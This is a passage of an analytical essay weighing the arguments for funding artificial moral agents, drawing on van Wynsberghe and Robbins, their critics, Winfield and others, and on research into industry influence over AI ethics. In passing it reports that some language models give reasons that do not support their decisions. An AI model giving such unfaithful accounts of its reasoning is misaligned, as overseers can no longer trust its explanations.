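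Going along with the user is often appropriate, as when someone asks for help planning a community garden. But it makes the model's own values hard to observe, because a model with firm commitments and one that simply agrees with people would behave alike in most of these conversations. The 3% in which Claude resisted are more informative, though a model that had only learned a list of forbidden requests would resist many of the same ones. To tell the difference, researchers would need requests that no rule forbids but that a decent person would still refuse, such as help with persuading an elderly father to give up his place on a transplant list.

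## Whether the reasons for funding moral machines hold up

In 2018 van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that money for artificial moral agents from funders "like Elon Musk" made it urgent to examine why researchers wanted to build them. Musk is a poor example because many of the grants he helped pay for were for other subjects, and the Navy's award would have been a better one. But their question was a good one, since most of the reasons they examined also appear in the abstracts, calls and reports that justified public spending.

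"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" announces six reasons but discusses seven under separate headings: inevitability, preventing harm, complexity, public trust, preventing misuse, better moral reasoning, and a better understanding of morality. It finds none of them good enough and proposes a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills.

Two replies went through the list of reasons. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate answers from eight machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons and Alan Winfield, who often disagreed with one another. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, defends building such machines for some purposes but not all.

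### Are moral machines inevitable?

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Funders heard similar arguments. Paul Bello told his conference audience that people were already building such machines, and Ronald Arkin said autonomous weapons were inevitable without a treaty. The usual reasoning is that robots will keep moving into hospitals, homes and armies, where their actions can hurt people, so they will have to reason about ethics.

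Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the first half of this argument but not the second. A therapy dog visits frail patients, and nobody expects it to be a moral agent. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works in a life-and-death setting, but it only advises a human operator. They also think the argument would cover too many machines. Matthias Scheutz wrote that any ordinary situation can become morally charged if what a robot does, or fails to do, could harm someone. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, every television and kettle connected to the internet would have to be a moral agent.

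The philosopher Fabio Fossa, who co-wrote the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that Corti is not a fair test because it does not act on its own. If an emergency service automated the operators' whole job, it would also hand the moral part of that job to the machine, whether or not anyone had planned for it. Fossa says that we can forbid driverless cars, ignore the moral side of driving, or build cars that respond to it, and he prefers the last option.

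This is a good argument about design, but if people can forbid the cars, the cars are not inevitable. Winfield agreed with the critics on this point. In 2019 the only explicit ethical agents he knew of were a handful of laboratory prototypes, and he thought it was too early for a moratorium on selling them because nobody had started to develop them commercially. Formosa and Ryan concede that an outcome being inevitable is no reason to favour it. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, add the common criticism that talk of inevitability overlooks governments, public resistance and culture. At most, the prospect that others will build moral machines is a reason to study them in advance.

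### Safe machines and moral machines

Scheutz also claimed that "the only way to minimize human harm" was to build morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers already have ordinary ways to prevent harm. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. A company that doesn't want its robot to injure people should make it safe and describe it as safe. Calling it moral invites people to believe that it cares about them, which may help sales but deceives customers.

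Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm will not pull you out of a river. A triage robot with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. And a robot designed only for safety would press a patient to take her tablets even when she has the right to refuse. They sensibly add that a machine needs moral judgement only where passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

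In Fossa's example, a patient who is very weak but has a clear mind decides to stop eating, and her robot carer keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would think it was wronging her.

These cases show that a safe robot can still act badly, but not that a robot has to reason about ethics to act well. Alejandro Rosas, another philosopher among the co-authors, notes that when a machine has a limited job, its designers can work out the ethics beforehand and give it rules that link facts to actions. The Andersons' program for refused treatment covered so few cases that a person could have worked them out beforehand. Preventing harm is therefore a strong reason to pay people to think about the ethics of what a robot does, but a weaker reason to pay for a robot that does this thinking itself.

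### Situations nobody foresaw

The argument from complexity is meant to fill that gap. In this argument, as robots become more complicated, engineers can no longer predict what they will do in new situations, so the robots need moral competence to govern themselves. Michael Anderson gave the National Science Foundation much the same reason, and Bello wanted machines to have moral common sense for cases that the laws of war leave open.

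Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where such machines operate. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes moves that its designers cannot predict, but this hurts nobody because it can only play Go. Robbins later developed this idea as "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan describe and criticise. A dishwasher washes plates inside a box, so it does not need to avoid hitting people with them. To envelop an AI system, people must know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For driverless cars, the box would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, with signs that the cars can read in any weather.

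Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would leave everyone outside them exposed to human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous than driverless cars. They also object that cars could still break down in front of one another inside a zone. The first objection is a good reason to allow driverless cars outside the zones, but it does not depend on the cars being moral, because a car that only braked sooner than a person would provide most of the benefit.

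Winfield is unconvinced by the argument from complexity for another reason. He says every robot behaves somewhat unpredictably because the world is unpredictable, especially when there are people in it. Rosas thinks the range of what a machine can know and do matters more than its unpredictability. A machine that could learn facts in any field and act on them would know a great deal about how people come to harm, and he thinks it would be unwise to build one without also teaching it that harm is bad.

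Rosas was describing something fairly distant in 2019. Language models can now discuss almost any subject, and companies let software agents built on them write programs and use websites for long stretches without a person approving each step. Such an agent isn't limited to a fixed set of moves, as a program that plays a board game is, and nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet. The argument from complexity is therefore much stronger than it was when van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected it.

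But an operator can still usefully restrict a machine that has wide autonomy, by withholding passwords, money or internet access. Moral training may also fail in the same unfamiliar situations that made it seem necessary. Ben Byford, a co-author who presents a podcast on machine ethics, observed that a moral agent built by machine learning would be a black box too, however good its designers' intentions. Moral competence is best seen as a second safeguard, worth funding because restrictions will sometimes fail.

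The proposed moratorium could also now apply to existing commercial products. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that they train towards written statements of values, though it is debatable whether these models are explicit ethical agents.

### Public trust

All three National Science Foundation abstracts for the Andersons' work argued that people would accept ethical machines more readily. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that public acceptance doesn't make a technology acceptable, just as people's acceptance of phones that track them doesn't make the tracking right. They also ask what or whom the public is supposed to trust. To trust the algorithm, people need to see how it works. A code of conduct would help them trust the designer, and to trust the development process they need standards and certificates, like those for fair-trade goods. None of this requires a robot that reasons about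 ethics. They also find it inconsistent to describe robots as unpredictable and then promise that people will trust them.

The philosopher Erica Neely argues in Poulsen and colleagues that people trust one another even though they are not transparent or perfectly consistent. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust in a thing's reliability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Moral reasoning might increase trust based on understanding but reduce trust in reliability. For example, an ordinary bomb explodes unless it is faulty, while a weapon that holds back when it detects a child is harder to predict. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines.

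That seems right, and it is a problem for funders who gave trust as a reason for funding moral machines. Winfield thought only field trials could settle the matter. He suspected that a robot wins trust by behaving as its user expects, whether or not its behaviour is ethical. An elderly woman should be able to ask her robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and find out over time whether its answers are reliable.

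The evidence since then is thin. In DARPA's triage trials, medics trusted software that shared their values only slightly more than software that didn't. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, reports that a study with 102 participants found it acceptable for a robot to adapt to its user's values. This suggests that people would accept such a robot, which is less than the critics asked for.

### Preventing misuse

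A moral robot might refuse to be misused. In the film *Robot & Frank*, for example, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that a robot could reliably tell misuse from use. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects alcohol and will not start. Letting her drive might save her life, but she might also kill someone on the road. In another example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

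Neely calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" to build moral machines, because people can misuse almost anything. Whether a robot should bring someone wine depends on its job. A robot meant to fetch things is like the grabbers people use to reach high shelves, and nobody wants a grabber that deliberates about whether to pick something up. Someone who agreed to a robot that looks after their health has in effect agreed to some refusals, though in palliative care even that robot should perhaps bring the wine.

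Formosa and Ryan think a relative would usually bring it. They argue that a robot able to weigh a person's freedom against their health is better than one that cannot consider either. They think the same about the car, because a fixed rule is also wrong when someone is running for her life. Poulsen wants moral robots in care work but disagrees about the car. He would never give a breathalyser any discretion, because its whole purpose is safety.

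A more serious difficulty, which Winfield repeats from his own experiments, is that an attacker could reverse a robot's ethical rules and make it dangerous. For household robots, preventing misuse therefore adds little to the case for funding.

It adds more for language models. A grabber extends its owner's reach, but a model can supply knowledge and skill that its user lacks, for example by writing convincing fraudulent letters to thousands of pensioners. The model's maker cannot supervise every conversation, so having the model refuse some requests is one of the main safeguards. It is less clear how much moral judgement refusal requires, and how much a well-designed list of forbidden requests could do.

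### Better than people?

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few human beings live as moral saints, but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further and suggested that humans should leave the planet to machines, which would behave better. Arkin made a more practical version of the same argument to the Army.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a machine better than people at moral reasoning requires a standard, and people disagree about what that standard is and how anyone could know it. A machine's consistency is valuable only if its judgements are right. Some philosophers think that good moral judgement requires emotions, which robots lack. People who hand moral decisions to machines may also become less skilled at making them.

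Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a car that must hit either a tree, killing its passenger, or a child. A human driver would act on instinct, while a car might have time to consider what is at stake. They argue that it is better to consider this than not to, whatever one thinks about moral truth. This argument is only partly convincing, because extra thought helps only if the car considers the right things. They describe a moral car that engineers could probably build today, which counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, but they call this approach simplistic.

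Nobody needs a complete theory of moral truth to judge that one agent behaves better than another. Rosas points out that few people would dismiss human rights as a fiction. A soldier who does not shoot prisoners behaves better than one who does, and the same comparison would apply to robots.

The argument that machines could be morally better than people lacks evidence. Arkin compared real soldiers with robots that nobody had built. Winfield said in 2019 that no existing machine was better than people at moral reasoning, and that his experiments had exposed the fallacy that robots resolve dilemmas better. Readers have since rated language models' moral evaluations highly, but some models also give reasons that do not support their decisions. Machines may well prove better than people in particular jobs, but a funder who relies on this argument should ask for a comparison with people doing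 the same job.

### Learning about morality by building machines

The last reason is that people will understand morality better by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Psychologists have found that emotion, evolution and irrelevant features of the situation influence people's moral judgements, so a machine that runs on ethical theory would not explain how people make them.

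This objection is fair against claims about psychology, but a builder can still learn about ethics. A program based on Bentham's utilitarianism may reveal little about how people think, but its programmer has to settle much that Bentham left vague. Formosa and Ryan add that trying to build moral machines helps test whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm, which many philosophers doubt. They also cite the Andersons' claim that their medical program found a principle nobody had stated before, though this was a small discovery about a small set of cases. The Andersons arguably learned more from finding that fixed weights for moral duties would not work.

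This is Winfield's main reason for doing the work, and he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand". He regards the work as science and remains sceptical about using moral machines in the real world. Of the seven reasons, this one holds up best against the criticism, and it suits the many grants in this field that paid for basic research. But it only justifies laboratory research, and is not a reason for an army to arm a robot or a hospital to buy one.

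### Do moral machines need moral psychology?

A funder could accept all seven reasons and still see no need to pay psychologists, because the reasons don't establish that building moral machines requires findings about human moral cognition. Scheutz assumed that it does when he wrote that robots must resolve morally charged situations "in human-like ways", and Bello based the Navy's programme on the same claim.

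One argument for the claim is that people have to understand the machines they work with. The other is that rules don't cover every situation. People deal with unforeseen situations every day, so how they do it may be worth studying. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, discusses a robot that follows an elderly woman around with a camera so that relatives can be "present" from a distance. When she goes into her bedroom, her privacy conflicts with her carers' need to check on her. Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, would have the robot store the preferences of the people affected and follow whichever ethical principle they favour in that kind of case. He also notes that people sometimes break rules to help others, and wants machines to be able to do the same.

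Nallur accepts the evidence that people have one system for rapid decisions and another for reflection, but calls it a fallacy to infer that a machine must have the same architecture. A computer can do in a second what takes a person an hour, so it may not need the same shortcuts.

His co-authors Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Govindarajulu begin from principles instead. Applying the principle "Premeditated murder is wrong" means working out the facts of a new case, including what the killer was thinking, and records of past cases do not contain those facts. They conclude that it is mathematically impossible to automate ethics by machine learning alone. This seems too strong, because a trained network can take the facts of a new case as its input, as Delphi did with its bears and children, and testers can then check its answers. Their argument is stronger against anyone who expects the network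 to supply the standard for that check, because a tester needs a definition of fairness from somewhere else to call the network's answers unfair.

Bello and Bringsjord responded to the lack of an agreed ethical theory by turning to everyday moral concepts, but that lack does not by itself require builders to consult psychologists. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) starts from the same problem and instead proposes an agent that infers its obligations from normative reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against an action.

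### From how people judge to what a machine should do

There are two main objections to relying on human judgement. People are inconsistent, as the kidney studies found, and an answer would not be correct just because everyone always gave it.

The second objection, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, concerns the following step:

1. Most people judge that the robot may leave its camera on in the bedroom.
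2. Therefore, the robot may leave its camera on in the bedroom.

The first statement is only about what people think, so a builder needs a further premise to infer the permission in the second. There are several candidates for that premise.

Almost nobody defends the simplest view, that whatever most people judge to be right is right, because it implies that every popular cruelty in history was right for as long as it was popular. A better view treats agreement as evidence of what is right, as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. But agreement is weaker evidence when people share a prejudice, just as witnesses who have all heard the same rumour add little to one another's testimony.

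Nallur's proposal seems to rest on a third premise, that people are entitled to have a machine follow their own values. This premise fits the camera case fairly well, since the privacy at stake is the patient's. It helps less if the patient wants the camera off and her daughter wants it on, or if a visitor is also in the room and nobody has asked whether they mind the camera.

Each of these premises is a moral claim, so no survey can establish it. A builder who relies on one needs to state it and defend it.

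How much the two objections matter depends on how the findings are used. A builder who copies a mental process can judge the copy by how well it works. The simulations in Winfield's robots, for example, would be just as useful even if people's minds worked differently. Evidence that people judge inconsistently is a reason to look for flaws in the copied process, but engineers can change the parts that cause trouble.

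Both objections are strongest when a machine predicts people's verdicts and then acts on its predictions. Inconsistent verdicts limit how accurate the predictions can be. Acting on the predictions also means moving from the first statement to the second, often without anyone stating the missing premise. The Duke researchers were more careful than most, because they used the public's choices only to break ties.

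Neither objection much weakens the case for research on what people expect of machines, because that research studies how people judge, including where they disagree. But its findings cannot determine what a robot should do. The claim that moral machines need moral psychology is therefore true only if it excludes the choice of values, which requires some other kind of argument.

### Whether funders shape the conclusions

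When researchers give weak reasons for work that attracts grants, readers may reasonably suspect that the money has influenced them. The published debate does not look one-sided, however. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing artificial moral agents, while two argued against it and seven were neutral. But a single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, and gave philosophical and ethical work priority over user studies and the technical work that received much of the money. Researchers who build moral robots on grants have usually accepted the case for building them.

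Poulsen and seven co-authors disagreed about nearly every reason, but they all thought the research worthwhile, which is also the point on which people who do such research have the most at stake. However, Winfield's British grant paid for a paper that argued against deploying ethical robots, so a funder does not always get the conclusion one would expect.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, tries to measure companies' influence on AI ethics more systematically. The researchers searched the journals *Nature* and *Science* with terms such as "machine learning" and "ethics". After they removed articles by journalists, 51 were left, of which 17 dealt with the ethical or social impact of AI. Ten of the 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a large technology company.

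This is a high proportion, but the sample is so small that it would have fallen to 47% if two fewer papers had counted. A paper counted even if its only tie was one author's old consulting fee. Most importantly, the figure measures who had ties, not what they concluded. The companies could have bought favourable opinions, or they could have hired people who went on to criticise them.

Research on other subjects gives some reason for concern about industry funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition science in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. Researchers' confidence in their own integrity is not much of a safeguard. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes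 that doctors tend to believe small gifts do not affect their behaviour, although they do. Unlike many nutrition studies, however, most papers on machine ethics do not test a product that the funder sells.

The more relevant danger may be that funders influence which questions researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the research in top journals had ties to industry that the authors could have disclosed, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. Research with such ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. The ties may not have caused this, since companies may seek out people who already study other things. But it suggests how a company could benefit from funding even entirely honest work on kidney patients, if the same researchers would otherwise have studied the company.

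Money can also affect which papers people read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers and found that researchers increasingly cite work funded by large technology companies, even though such work makes up a declining share of papers at top AI conferences. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites critics who see companies' support for AI ethics as a way to improve their public image, but it also cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can take on more novel topics.

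All of these studies concern companies, whereas much of the money for moral machines came from armed forces, science agencies and foundations. Their influence is easiest to see before the research begins. Bello wrote the Navy's topic around his own doubts about strict rules, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation refused in advance to pay for machines that would replace human moral decisions. To find out whether such funders also affect conclusions, researchers would need to have each paper's conclusions classified by readers who did not know who had paid for it, then compare funded papers with unfunded ones. This would be difficult in machine ethics, because building a robot usually takes a grant, and there may be few unfunded papers to compare.
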